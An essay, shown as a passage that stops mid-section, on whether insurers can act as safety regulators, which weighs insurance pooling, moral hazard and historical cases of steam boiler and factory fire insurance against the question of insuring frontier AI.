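# Insurers as safety regulators and whether the conditions that made them work hold for AI

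## How insurance can reduce accidents, and what it needs to do so

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes a fixed payment, called a premium, and promises to pay for certain losses if they happen. Its main purpose is to spread the cost of losses over many people. In some industries insurers have also tried to prevent losses by inspecting factories, paying for research into safer equipment and charging careless customers more. Legal scholars call this "regulation by insurance", and it is also known as insurer-led safety governance.

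People in law and policy are now debating whether insurers could do this for artificial intelligence (AI). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and concludes that insurers could help if governments pushed them to. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has a stake in the answer, though the company did not pay for the research. The answer may also depend on the kind of AI. A self-driving car, a piece of business software, a consumer chatbot and a frontier model can do very different kinds of harm, and insurers may be good at reducing only some of them.

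### Premiums and pooling

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. If a $200,000 house has a 1 in 100 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $2,000. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, divide the rest of the premium into an allowance for the insurer's expenses and a safety margin. The margin is needed because losses may run above the average in a given year and because the insurer may have estimated the average wrongly. Most owners will accept a price somewhat above $2,000, because a certain small cost is easier to bear than a small chance of losing the house.

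Pooling deals with the first uncertainty. One house either burns or does not, but across thousands of houses the average loss is fairly predictable, provided that the fires have little to do with one another. Let s be the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy (roughly, how far it tends to stray from its average), n the number of policies, and r the correlation between the losses on any two of them. If r is 0 the losses are unrelated, and if r is 1 they rise and fall together. The spread of the average loss per policy is then

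s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

The formula for the spread is the square root of the variance of the average. That variance is the sum of n terms of s², one for each policy, and n(n − 1) terms of r × s², one for each ordered pair of different policies, all divided by n². It simplifies to s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

With 10,000 policies and no correlation, the spread is 0.01s. With a correlation of just 0.01, it is about 0.10s, which is ten times as large and about the same as for 99 independent policies. For the houses in the example, s is about $19,900, so the spread per policy rises from about $200 to about $2,000, as much as the expected loss. An insurer that expects to pay out $20 million in a year would have to be ready to pay $40 million in a fairly ordinary bad year, rather than $22 million. Selling more policies hardly helps, because the spread can never fall below s × √r.

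Losses are correlated when one cause harms many policyholders at once, such as a fire that spreads from house to house or a flaw in software that thousands of businesses use. Correlated losses are a serious problem for an insurer even when the correlation looks negligible.

Pooling does not reduce the second uncertainty. If the true chance of fire is 2 in 100, the insurer has underpriced every policy by half, and each new customer adds to the shortfall. Insurers can also miss a danger altogether. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and many then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, as Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.

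### Why insurance can weaken care or strengthen it

People have less reason to avoid a loss they will not bear. Economists call this moral hazard, but lawyers worried about it long before they did. *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) traces the worry through American law. An 1823 treatise argued that a contract to cover a man's own negligence could only injure the community. Fifty years later, the Supreme Court considered whether carriers such as railroads could contract out of their duty of care, and quoted a New York judge who blamed such contracts for a growing number of accidents.

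Liability insurance, which pays what a policyholder owes to other people, reached the United States only in the 1880s. The worry that insurance makes people less careful was stronger here than for property insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. A factory owner with fire insurance still fears being hurt in a fire, but when the victims are strangers, the owner may be careful mainly to avoid losing money. Courts accepted liability insurance anyway. They came to see that it helped victims collect and, Abraham notes, that an insurer could vary the premium with the risk.

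That last point is the main reason insurance can strengthen care as well as weaken it. Suppose a sprinkler system costs $600 a year and is worth buying because it halves the chance of fire in the $200,000 house, cutting the expected loss by $1,000. An insured owner has a financial reason to install it if the insurer takes $1,000 off the premium, but not if the premium stays the same. With the discount, the owner may be more likely to act than an uninsured owner who prefers not to think about fires.

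Insurance can do more to reduce accidents when a firm is "judgment-proof", meaning that it could cause more harm than it could pay for. A company with $10 million in assets loses at most $10 million, even if it does $1 billion of damage. A premium that reflects the whole risk makes the company pay for that risk in advance, year by year. But such a company has little reason to buy that much cover voluntarily, so proposals to use insurance this way usually include a legal requirement to buy it.

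Studies of American car insurance have found evidence for both effects. Trout cites Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong signs of moral hazard as more drivers bought cover, and Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, who found that drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30 percent safer. The monitored drivers were volunteers and already safer than average, so the second result may not apply to other drivers.

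Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that when a state closed its public fund for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks and tank owners turned to private insurers, leaks fell by more than 20 percent, or more than 3,000 leaks over eight years. The insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace bad tanks before they failed. This is good evidence that insurance priced by risk prevents more leaks than a public fund that pays for everyone's leaks. It doesn't show whether the owners took more care than they would have with no cover.

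### What insurers can do about risk

Insurers call their efforts to prevent losses "loss control." The most basic tool is pricing by risk. In a Cato Institute summary of their work, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue give the example of an antitheft transmitter for cars, which often earned a 20 percent discount. They liken such prices to a tax on risk. Unlike a government rule that makes everyone buy the safeguard, a discount lets policyholders choose, and they will buy it where it costs less than it saves.

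Insurers can also leave part of the loss with the policyholder, usually through a deductible, the initial part of any claim that the insurer does not pay. They can carry out inspections. Pollution insurers, for instance, send engineers to see how a landfill handles its waste. They can also make cover conditional on certain safeguards, and refuse a claim if the policyholder broke the conditions or lied on the application. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that checking the applications of only the few who later make claims is much cheaper than verifying everyone's in advance, and that the threat of a refused claim still gives all applicants a reason to be truthful.

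An insurer can refuse to cover someone, and how much that matters depends on what the person can do without insurance. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, observes that in the United States most people cannot get a mortgage without home insurance, drive legally in most states without liability cover, or easily practice medicine or law without a professional policy. In those settings, a refusal can keep someone out of the activity.

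Some loss control isn't aimed at any single customer. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models and publishes the ratings, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. An individual driver would gain too little from such research to fund it, but insurers that together cover most drivers can recover the cost through fewer claims.

Insurers have a commercial motive to prevent accidents. Once an insurer has collected the premium, it saves money on every accident that doesn't happen, and an insurer with safer customers can undercut its rivals. But this motive has limits. If an insurer spends heavily to make a factory safer, a competitor can offer the factory a lower premium the next year without having spent anything. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers as a group also have a long-term interest in risk persisting,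 because without it they would have nothing to sell. Other scholars dispute that this interest governs what insurers do. Competition for this year's customers does give insurers a reason to reduce risk, but the industry can still underinvest in safety even if no insurer wants risk to persist.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) gave the argument its modern form in *Outsourcing Regulation*. They argue that private insurers already replace or supplement government safety regulation in many areas. Insurers sometimes regulate better, on their account, because they have more information and lose money when they misjudge a risk, whereas a safety agency does not pay for the accidents its mistakes allow. On this view, insurance can reduce moral hazard as well as cause it, by turning a vague threat of being sued into a specific list of precautions.

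Kenneth Abraham, by then a leading skeptic, and Daniel Schwarcz set out the limits in 2022. Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. If insurance makes a firm careless and the insurer's inspections then restore half of the lost care, there are still more accidents than there would have been without insurance, and it seems odd to call that regulation. They apply the same reasoning to deductibles, which they regard as the absence of insurance for part of the loss. Trout grants that they have a point there, but replies that even a small deductible can change behavior by more than its size would suggest.

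Trout proposes a model of when each side is right. It starts with how distorted a firm's incentives were before it bought insurance. The firm may be judgment-proof, expect a government bailout, skimp on safety to beat a competitor or be overconfident. Insurance then adds moral hazard, which the insurer's loss control counteracts. Trout calls the result a "net regulatory effect" if loss control more than offsets the moral hazard.

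Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right level of care is 100 and a firm without insurance takes 60. Cover lowers this to 40, but the insurer's demands raise it by 35, to 75, so the firm ends up safer than it was without insurance. If the firm had started at 95, cover would lower its care to 75, and even a perfect insurer could raise it only to 100. That gain of 5 would take a great deal of inspecting, and a lazy insurer would leave the firm less safe than before. Insurers can therefore improve safety most where firms have the weakest incentives to take care, but whether they do depends on how hard and how well they work.

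Trout finds that insurers put more effort into preventing accidents when they have a few large customers rather than many small ones, and when a single loss could seriously hurt them. People in the industry told him that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits (the most the insurer will pay) above roughly $100 million. Specialist insurers do better than generalists, and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Studies of pollution insurance partly fit this pattern. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made matters worse, while insurance for oil spills and leaking tanks seems to have made them better.

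The model is more useful for organizing the evidence than for predicting the size of any effect, because Trout relies mainly on economic theory and does not try to quantify the corrections. It implies that insurance has the most potential to reduce rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers can stop buying a product that injures them but a stranger downwind of a chemical plant has no such option. Trout accepts that these losses are also the hardest to pool, but argues that fear of a huge claim will drive insurers to study and monitor the risk. It could, but an insurer can also avoid such claims by writing an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy.

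### Staying solvent and making anyone safer

The best-known checklist in the academic literature for what insurers can cover is a set of nine criteria that Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982. As Biener and colleagues present them, five are actuarial: losses should be random and independent, the largest possible loss manageable, the average loss moderate, the number of exposures large, and moral hazard and adverse selection not excessive. (Adverse selection is the tendency of those with the worst hidden risks to buy the most cover.) Two concern the market and require that the premium be affordable while covering the insurer's costs, and that the limits on cover be acceptable. The last two are that public policy and the law allow the insurance.

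A risk could meet all nine of Berliner's criteria without insurance preventing any accidents. Berliner was asking whether an insurer could sell the cover and survive, and he treated carelessness only as something to keep within limits. Trout gives the example of insurance against computer attacks, which has been profitable even though insurers find individual customers hard to assess, because crude indicators such as company size and industry predict total claims well enough. A premium based on those indicators may discourage a firm from doing more of a risky activity, but it gives the firm no reason to do the activity more carefully.

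Insurer-led safety governance therefore seems to need more than insurability. Seven conditions are plausible candidates:

1. Frequent observable losses: a record of claims lets the insurer estimate the risk and learn which precautions reduce it.
2. Inspectable hazards: an insurer can reward care only if it can tell a careful policyholder from a careless one at a reasonable cost.
3. Codified safe practice: a written standard gives inspectors something to check and policyholders something definite to do.
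4. Bounded and largely uncorrelated damage: without it, pooling fails and one event can bankrupt the insurer or drive it out of the market.
5. Clear causation: a liability insurer has little reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace to its policyholder.
6. Mostly accidental loss: a fire does not study the sprinklers, but a criminal can study a safeguard and find a way around it.
7. Insurer leverage: a higher price or a refusal changes behavior only if the policyholder needs the cover and cannot easily get it elsewhere.

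Bounded, uncorrelated damage matters mostly for solvency. Where damage could be very large or hit many policyholders at once, an insurer can often protect itself with exclusions and low limits, which leave the worst losses to someone else. Inspectable hazards, codified practice and leverage over policyholders matter mostly for safety, since an insurer can make money without any of them. Frequent losses, clear causation and accidental loss matter for both solvency and safety.

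Some of the seven conditions may not be necessary. For example, insurers have built physical models of hurricanes, which make them less dependent on past claims. If insurers made an industry safer while one of the conditions was missing, that condition is at most helpful. Nuclear power and cyber insurance are informative for this reason, because insurers took on nuclear power with almost no accidents to learn from, and many cyber losses are deliberate. Steam boilers and electrical wiring met most of the conditions, so they can show what insurers achieve in that situation, but it is harder to learn from them which condition mattered.

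## Steam boiler inspection, 1866 to 1915

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. In the nineteenth century boilers powered factories, mines, ships and railroads, and they sometimes exploded when the metal gave way. Insurers began inspecting them in the 1850s and 1860s, and people who want insurers to oversee AI now cite those inspections as a precedent. Weil (2026), for example, does so in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* to support making frontier AI developers carry liability insurance.

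### Inspection without insurance in Manchester

Eighteenth-century boilers seldom exploded, because they rarely ran above 10 pounds per square inch (psi). In the early 1800s engineers began to use pressures above 30 psi, which made steam cheaper but strained the metal. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes attendants who put bricks on the safety valve, which releases steam before the pressure gets too high. It also describes a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four floors of workers. Recorded explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, when they killed 710 people. Better record-keeping probably explains some of the increase.

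Boiler owners had little to fear from the law. An injured worker usually had to prove that the employer had been personally negligent, and few workers could afford to sue. Coroners' juries nearly always called deaths from explosions accidental. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". In Trout's model, owners' incentives to prevent explosions were poor before they bought insurance, so insurers had plenty of room to improve them.

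In January 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users founded an association in Manchester that employed its own inspectors, who could only advise. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The association refused to sell insurance because it thought cover would make owners careless. Fairbairn hoped that private inspection would remove any excuse for government inspection.

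Some steam users disliked paying for inspections by an association that lost nothing if a boiler it had passed blew up. From 1859 rival companies sold them inspection and insurance together. The association lost so much business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, which Bartrip calls insurance in all but name.

Insurers did not always inspect carefully, though, even with their own money at risk. Some owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, because this was a cheap way to get them inspected. With so little to lose, the insurer sometimes didn't think it worth sending an inspector.

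### What Hartford's customers paid for

In Hartford, Connecticut, members of a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club had been debating a similar plan since 1857. According to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (now HSB) in its own history, they thought insurance would give owners a reason to have boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection. The company opened in 1866 and had no American competitor for 17 years. In 2026 it introduced a policy for AI losses.

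In the early years, a plant with two boilers running at 80 psi paid 1 percent, or $40 a year, for $4,000 of cover, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written around 1916. At higher pressures the rate rose to as much as 1.5 percent. By Fitch's time, inspection took about half of premium income, leaving the other half for claims, commissions and administration. He warned that an insurer that tried to save money on inspection risked a large rise in its loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims.

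Fitch also set out what he thought was the best formula for a basic premium: $25 per boiler for inspection and expenses, $2 for each $1,000 of cover, and another 10 cents per $1,000 for each boiler, adjusted for the cost of travel in the district. One boiler with $10,000 of cover would cost $25 + $20 + $1, or $46, before the adjustment. More than half of that was for inspection and expenses rather than claims.

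The formula gives no discount for a well-kept boiler. Insurers knew that some industries and types of boiler had worse records than others, but they influenced individual owners mainly by inspecting boilers and threatening to withdraw cover. Boiler insurance is therefore weak evidence that insurers make people careful by pricing risk.

### An inspection and its findings

On October 11, 1907, inspector T. P. Ware examined two boilers belonging to the city of Fort Worth, Texas. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) list the steps an owner had to take before a full inspection: draining and washing the boiler, opening the manholes and handholes, letting the furnace cool, and removing the steam gauge for testing.

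In his report, from Hartford Steam Boiler (1907), Ware found no scale (the mineral crust that hard water leaves on hot metal), corrosion, or pitting inside the boiler, and no sign of distress in the seams where the plates joined. The bracing was sound, and the openings to the gauges and other fittings were clear. Outside, he found no leaks at the seams or tube ends, and the fittings worked.

According to Fitch, Hartford's inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. The most common defect was scale stuck to the metal, with 42,673 cases. Scale keeps water from cooling the plate, so the plate can overheat and weaken, but the inspectors classed only 1,557 of these cases as dangerous. Defective tubes and flues, which carry hot gas or water through the boiler, made up almost a third of the dangerous defects. The inspectors also found 1,489 overloaded safety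 valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

Inspectors did not always examine the inside of a boiler. *The Locomotive*, Hartford Steam Boiler's journal, reported that in November 1889 the company's inspectors visited 9,204 boilers but examined only 3,552 both internally and externally. They also gave 640 a hydrostatic test, filling the boiler with water and raising the pressure. Water is much safer than steam for this test because it barely expands if the metal splits.

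Even a thorough inspector could miss a dangerous crack, because in many boilers the plates overlapped at the seams and could hide cracks that formed there. Farm Collector reprints an account of a four-year-old boiler that exploded and killed an inspector. The boiler was well made, its plates had passed careful tests, and its boiler room was among the best equipped in the area. The chief inspector blamed a hidden crack of this kind and had found several similar cases.

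### When an owner refused repairs

Hartford's inspectors condemned 478 boilers in 1889, but an insurer had power over an owner only through the policy. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told Parliament in 1870 that his firm could not shut down a dangerous boiler and could only refuse to renew the insurance. He knew of owners who had kept using boilers after his company dropped them, sometimes with disastrous results. Another officer of the company complained that customers were reluctant to stop production for an inspection. In those cases, the company had to give up the policy or inspect only the outside of the boiler.

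An owner could therefore avoid the insurer's demands by not buying insurance, and in Britain most did. In 1870, private inspectors examined fewer than 20,000 of Britain's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers.

State laws could make an insurer's refusal matter more. California's draft rules of 1916 required yearly inspections of most boilers and accepted an insurer's inspection in place of the state's if the insurer's inspectors had passed a state examination. An insurer that refused or canceled cover had to report its reasons and the boiler's location immediately. Under rules like these, an owner who lost an insurer would then have to satisfy a government inspector.

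### The code came after decades of inspection

When Hartford began work, American boiler makers had no shared standards. The company developed its own specifications, the Hartford Standards, in 1888. A manufacturers' association adopted them the following year, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, a history of the national body for boiler inspectors. By then Hartford had been inspecting boilers for 22 years.

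Its journal also passed on what engineers knew about boilers and what they did not understand. In February 1890 it compared two rules for the strength of flat boiler ends with experimental results. For an end that burst at 280 psi, a well-known theoretical rule gave 43 psi and a rule fitted to the experiments gave 270. The journal warned that even the fitted rule might not hold for ends of other proportions, and recommended domed ends, whose strength engineers could calculate more reliably.

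Binding rules came only after disasters. On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015) quotes a Hartford manager who saw no carelessness and blamed a defect "that was impossible to discover". Another boiler exploded in Lynn, also in Massachusetts, in 1906. Manufacturers had complained of needless government interference, but the state created a Board of Boiler Rules, whose first rules filled three pages, and passed a law on boiler operation and inspection in 1907.

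Other states then wrote their own rules, and a boiler maker might have to meet many of them. Brennan quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a common standard. Its members included an insurance engineer, and its chairman had served on the Massachusetts board. The first ASME Boiler Code, dated 1914, appeared in 1915 and had 114 small pages, according to ASME.

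The committee wrote that it had tried not to depart too widely from existing practice, so the code largely recorded what careful makers and inspectors already did. Insurers had helped develop that practice, and the code was partly a result of their work. But they had not been able to make every owner follow that practice, and the states had to pass laws to do so.

Central to such codes is a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler may run. Iowa Administrative Code's *Maximum allowable working pressure for steel boilers* (2012) still applies it to power boilers installed before July 1983:

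P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

TS is the tensile strength of the steel (the stress at which it breaks), t is the thickness of the plate, R is the inside radius of the shell, E is the strength of the seam as a fraction of that of solid plate, and FS is the safety factor.

The formula comes from balancing the forces on a ring of boiler shell one inch long, divided into two halves. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force of P × 2R. The metal at the two cuts holds them together with a force of at most 2 × TS × t, which a seam reduces to 2 × TS × t × E. Setting the two forces equal gives the bursting pressure, TS × t × E / R. Dividing this by the safety factor gives the maximum pressure an inspector will allow.

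Iowa assumes that boiler steel has a strength of 55,000 psi when the true figure is unknown. At that strength, a boiler with a 30-inch radius, plate 0.5 inches thick and a seam 70 percent as strong as the plate should burst at about 642 psi. A safety factor of 5 limits its working pressure to about 128 psi. If corrosion thins the whole plate to 0.4 inches, the limit drops to about 103 psi.

*The Locomotive* had printed nearly the same rule in 1890, without a separate term for the seam. Two inspectors who use such a formula and take the same measurements will set the same limit. Nobody can yet set limits for an AI model this consistently. The safety factor also allows for some of what inspectors cannot see. Iowa's minimum is normally 4, but 8 for horizontal tubular boilers with a continuous overlapping seam more than 12 feet long, and such seams can hide cracks.

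### How much credit the insurers deserve

Boiler explosions in Britain fell from 66 in 1870 to 38 in 1885, and deaths fell from 82 to 33, although the number of boilers grew greatly. Private inspection may have contributed, but is hard to credit with most of the improvement. Insurers and associations already inspected up to a fifth of boilers in 1870, so the figures for that year already reflected any benefit to those boilers. For inspection to explain a further drop of more than 40 percent in explosions, inspectors would have had to reach many more boilers or become much better at their work.

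Boilers were also improving. Mild steel, which is stronger than wrought iron, began to replace it in 1865, and drilling and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. An 1880 law made employers more liable for injuries to workers. Bartrip also lists greater care by managers and workers, and medical treatment that kept more of the injured alive. He does not try to estimate how much each cause contributed. He concludes that the private inspectors had good safety records but could not control explosions nationally, because inspection was voluntary.

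The clearest comparison of inspected and uninspected boilers comes from the Manchester association. Grace's Guide reports that, as of 1896, only one of the 44 explosions the association recorded in a year involved a member's boiler. The significance of this figure depends on what share of the country's boilers the members owned. If they owned 5 percent, and these were no safer than the rest, about two of the 44 explosions would have been theirs, so a result of one would be little evidence that inspection prevented explosions.

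Selection could make the members look safer even if they had owned half the boilers. Witnesses in 1870 suggested that the firms that paid for inspection were those that already looked after their equipment. Insurers also turned away bad boilers, and if one later exploded, the explosion counted against the uninsured even though the insurer had prevented nothing.

Hartford counted 170 boiler explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in 1880, as Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported at the time. For 1889, the company counted 180 explosions and 304 deaths. It relied heavily on newspaper reports for these counts. The number of boilers was probably growing, so the risk per boiler may have fallen, but the totals do not suggest that 23 years of insurance had brought boiler explosions under control nationally.

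The rate at which Hartford found dangerous defects is no better as a measure of progress. In January 1871 its inspectors found 163 in 1,030 boilers, or about 16 per 100, according to HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), a reprint of an 1871 article. In November 1889 the rate was 7 per 100. But another early report, in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, gives 26 in 332 boilers, or 8 per 100. The rate varied too much from month to month to show a trend.

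Railroad locomotives offer a comparison in which insurers played little part, since most had no boiler insurance. Their record was very bad, but Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions after the federal government began to regulate their design, construction and inspection. He had only a year or two of figures, but he was writing for the insurance business and had no obvious motive to flatter the government. Electric motors and internal combustion engines cannot explain much of the improvement before 1916, because Fitch wrote that electricity had not yet seriously affected boiler insurance.

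A bill for government inspection of British boilers failed in 1869, probably because the private inspection companies lobbied against it, and Bartrip thinks the Manchester association almost certainly delayed government action. Insurers very likely prevented some explosions among their customers, since repairing a safety valve or replacing a tube removes a danger. In the United States, they probably contributed more by training inspectors and working out standards that states could later make compulsory. It is less clear that British insurers did more good than the public inspection they helped to prevent would have done.

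### Boilers and the seven conditions

| Condition | Around 1866 | Around 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent observable losses | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectable hazards | Mostly | Mostly, except hidden cracks |
| Codified safe practice | No | Yes |
| Bounded and largely uncorrelated damage | Yes | Yes, though policies were larger |
| Clear causation | For property, yes; for injuries, often not | Better for injuries |
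| Mostly accidental loss | Yes | Yes |
| Insurer leverage | Weak | Stronger where states required inspection |

Insurers could learn from the defects they found during inspections as well as from explosions. In 1889 Hartford found 8,420 dangerous defects in the boilers it inspected, while the whole country had 180 explosions. Most of those defects would probably not have caused an explosion soon, but inspectors learned from them which parts failed, and where, before anyone was hurt.

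The damage was also small enough for insurers to pool. For years they thought about $5,000 of cover per boiler was enough. The Brockton explosion destroyed about $250,000 of property, and 36 boilers blew up together at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894, but each of these accidents happened at one place. Fitch judged the danger of catastrophe to be far smaller than in fire insurance, though boiler insurers also had far less premium income to meet it.

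Causation was easy to establish partly because of what the insurers covered. Hartford's first policies paid for damage to the boiler, the machinery and the buildings, so nobody had to prove negligence before the company owed money. The owner also wanted to avoid an explosion, since it would wreck his own factory. Cover for deaths and injuries came later. Weil's proposal depends on liability insurance from the start, and much of the harm he has in mind would fall on people who neither make nor use the AI.

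## Fire insurance, sprinklers and the testing of electrical goods

Unlike a boiler explosion, which usually wrecked one site, a fire could burn much of a city. American insurers became good at preventing factory fires well before they could reliably pay the claims from a city fire.

### Mill owners who insured one another

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile mill owner, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had protected his mill against fire. The insurer refused. Rates were rising that year for every mill owner, whatever their record, according to Hagley, a museum and library of business history. FM's *Our history* says Allen recruited other owners who had taken similar precautions, and they founded a mutual. FM is the modern successor of that company and other New England "factory mutuals".

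Members of a mutual paid a premium in advance and got back whatever the company did not need, but had to pay more if losses were too high. This gave them only a weak reason to be careful. Boston Manufacturers Mutual, founded in 1850, began with 110 members, so an average member's share of the company's payout for a fire in his own mill would have been less than 1 percent. The mutuals relied more on choosing their members, inspecting mills and dropping owners who neglected theirs.

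Executives made the first inspections and engineers later took over, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. In *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900), Edward Atkinson said that before he became president of Boston Manufacturers in 1878, its officers visited each mill about once a year, usually a few weeks before its policy expired. He introduced quarterly inspections and canceled policies on mills that could not meet his standard.

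He also tabulated the causes of past fires. Broken lanterns had caused many of them, and he could not find one safe lantern in use in the mills. The company spent five years working with a manufacturer on a safe one that mills could afford. Several mills had lost their roofs after rats built nests of oily rags behind the attic walls and the oil caught fire by itself. Mixing one part mineral oil with two parts lard oil removed that danger. A single owner would have seen too few fires to notice these patterns.

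### Sprinklers and the price of cover

Many mills had perforated water pipes along the ceiling, but someone had to open a valve to use them. *Automatic Sprinkler Protection* (Dana, 1919) describes two mill fires in Fall River, Massachusetts, where this system failed. In 1877, workers opened the valve but got no water because a second valve behind it was closed, and the fire cost $398,000. In 1884, at another mill, the fire reached the tower that held the valves before anyone could open them.

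An automatic sprinkler releases water when heat melts a piece of solder, so only the sprinklers near the fire open and nobody has to be there to turn them on. Atkinson decided in 1880 that his members must install sprinklers, whatever the cost, although two of his fellow insurance executives objected. Members had completed more than half of the installation within ten years and all of it within twenty. The mutuals also required stairways to be closed off from the work floors, according to *The Fireproof Building*.

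Sprinklers cost about 1 percent of the property's value, and pumps, pipes and hydrants cost up to another 1.5 percent. For comparison, the company's premiums in 1850 and 1851 averaged about $1 per $100 of cover. They ranged from 40 cents for some storehouses to $1.50 for certain mills, which was about three-quarters of what stock companies (insurers owned by shareholders) charged.

Over its first fifty years, Boston Manufacturers' losses averaged 16.5 cents per $100. Atkinson expected 10 cents or less in future, after subtracting 2.5 cents for five unusual fires and 4 cents for other large losses since 1880 that full sprinkler protection would probably have prevented.

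His figures also allow a rough comparison with the rest of the country. Americans paid about $132 million in fire premiums in 1899 on more than $20 billion of property, or about 66 cents per $100. In 1882, insurers had paid out about 60 percent of premiums in claims. If that share was the same in 1899, national losses were about 40 cents per $100, more than twice the mutual's average.

The comparison favors the mutuals, because they turned away bad mills and did not insure crowded city districts. Atkinson also gave one average for the fifty years rather than separate rates before and after sprinklers. His account of paper mills is better evidence, because it follows one kind of property over time. Paper mills' losses had been far above average, partly because of long hollow roofs over the machines. The insurers raised rates until owners changed the design, and in the ten years to 1900 Boston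 Manufacturers had no paper-mill loss above $5,000. Some of that may have been luck, but the earlier losses had been so bad that the mutuals had considered no longer insuring paper mills.

Picker rooms, where machines loosened raw cotton, were at first too dangerous for the mutuals to insure. Owners then protected these rooms so heavily that fire losses there, relative to the rooms' value, fell below those in the main mills.

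Sprinklers are better evidence than boilers that lower premiums change what owners do. Dana, who managed an inspection bureau in Boston, thought premium discounts were the most powerful force behind the spread of sprinklers. According to Canutesoft's *History of Fire Sprinkler Systems 1881-1888*, a promoter named Parmelee spent 1881 and early 1882 winning over insurers in England because he believed mill owners would not pay for sprinklers without a cut in premiums. Sprinklers were easier to reward than general carefulness because an insurer could easily check that a mill had them.

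Stock companies were slower to act. A committee of their trade association praised automatic sprinklers in 1875, but the companies did little about them for roughly ten years. The factory mutuals covered only about 4 percent of the country's insured fire risks, so most property owners had an insurer less interested in prevention. Atkinson described the usual approach as "betting that bad risks will not burn".

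### Who paid to test electrical goods

Early electric lighting brought bare wires into factories full of cotton, and small fires were very common in the first year. The mutuals' experts wrote rules for safe installation, and by 1900 Atkinson's company had not blamed any considerable loss on electricity.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which became the laboratory best known for electrical safety, began with the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Insurers hesitated to cover a fair with miles of wiring and hired a young engineer, William Merrill, to inspect it. *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025) recounts that two local insurers' associations then funded a laboratory for him in 1894. The next year its staff of three completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The laboratory was incorporated under its present name in 1901, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters,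 the stock companies' trade association, soon became its main supporter.

Manufacturers wanted the UL label because buyers trusted it, and they paid UL to inspect their goods. The number of labels rose from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923. Manufacturers still pay for the testing.

Who funds a laboratory may affect how strict it is. Fire insurers could lose money if UL passed a dangerous lamp, whereas the lamp's maker lost a sale if UL failed it. A laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees therefore has a reason to be lenient. UL had some protection against this because insurers still supported it and a label that nobody trusted would have been worthless to manufacturers. Manufacturers' fees are less worrying when the people who would bear the losses can reject the certificate. Weil draws on UL's history to argue against auditors paid by AI developers.

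Insurers also wrote shared rules. In 1892 the National Board brought together the inspectors insurers employed to check electric lighting, and in 1897 it published what is now the National Electrical Code. The factory mutuals had their own rules for installing sprinklers, but the stock companies had no common standard, and local boards around the country approved different devices. Stock insurers met in Boston in 1895 to write a shared sprinkler standard, according to AXA XL's *Celebrating 125 Years of Preventing Losses*. The meeting led to the founding of the National Fire Protection Association in 1896.

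Cities and states later wrote much of this work into law. Crawford and Goh credit it with much of the fall in American home fires, from more than 750,000 in 1980 to about 350,000 in 2023. That fall came about eighty years after the first codes, and smoking also declined during that time, so it is weak evidence of what the early insurers achieved.

### When whole cities burned

Atkinson thought mutual insurance unsafe in crowded city districts, where a careful owner might have a dangerous neighbor over whom he had no control. Stock companies insured these districts anyway, and a single fire could bring them hundreds of claims. The historian Dalit Baranoff, in *Shaped by Risk*, describes repeated waves of insurer bankruptcies. The 1835 fire in New York destroyed the business district and bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 local fire insurers. Baranoff also gives figures for four later fires:

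| Fire | Insured losses | Insurers that failed | Share of claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1871 | $90–100 million | 68 of about 200 | About 40% |
| Boston, 1872 | More than $50 million | 32 more | About 70% |
| Baltimore, 1904 | $55 million | A few, all from Maryland | 90% |
| San Francisco, 1906 | About $230 million | 20 suspended business, some only temporarily | About 90% |

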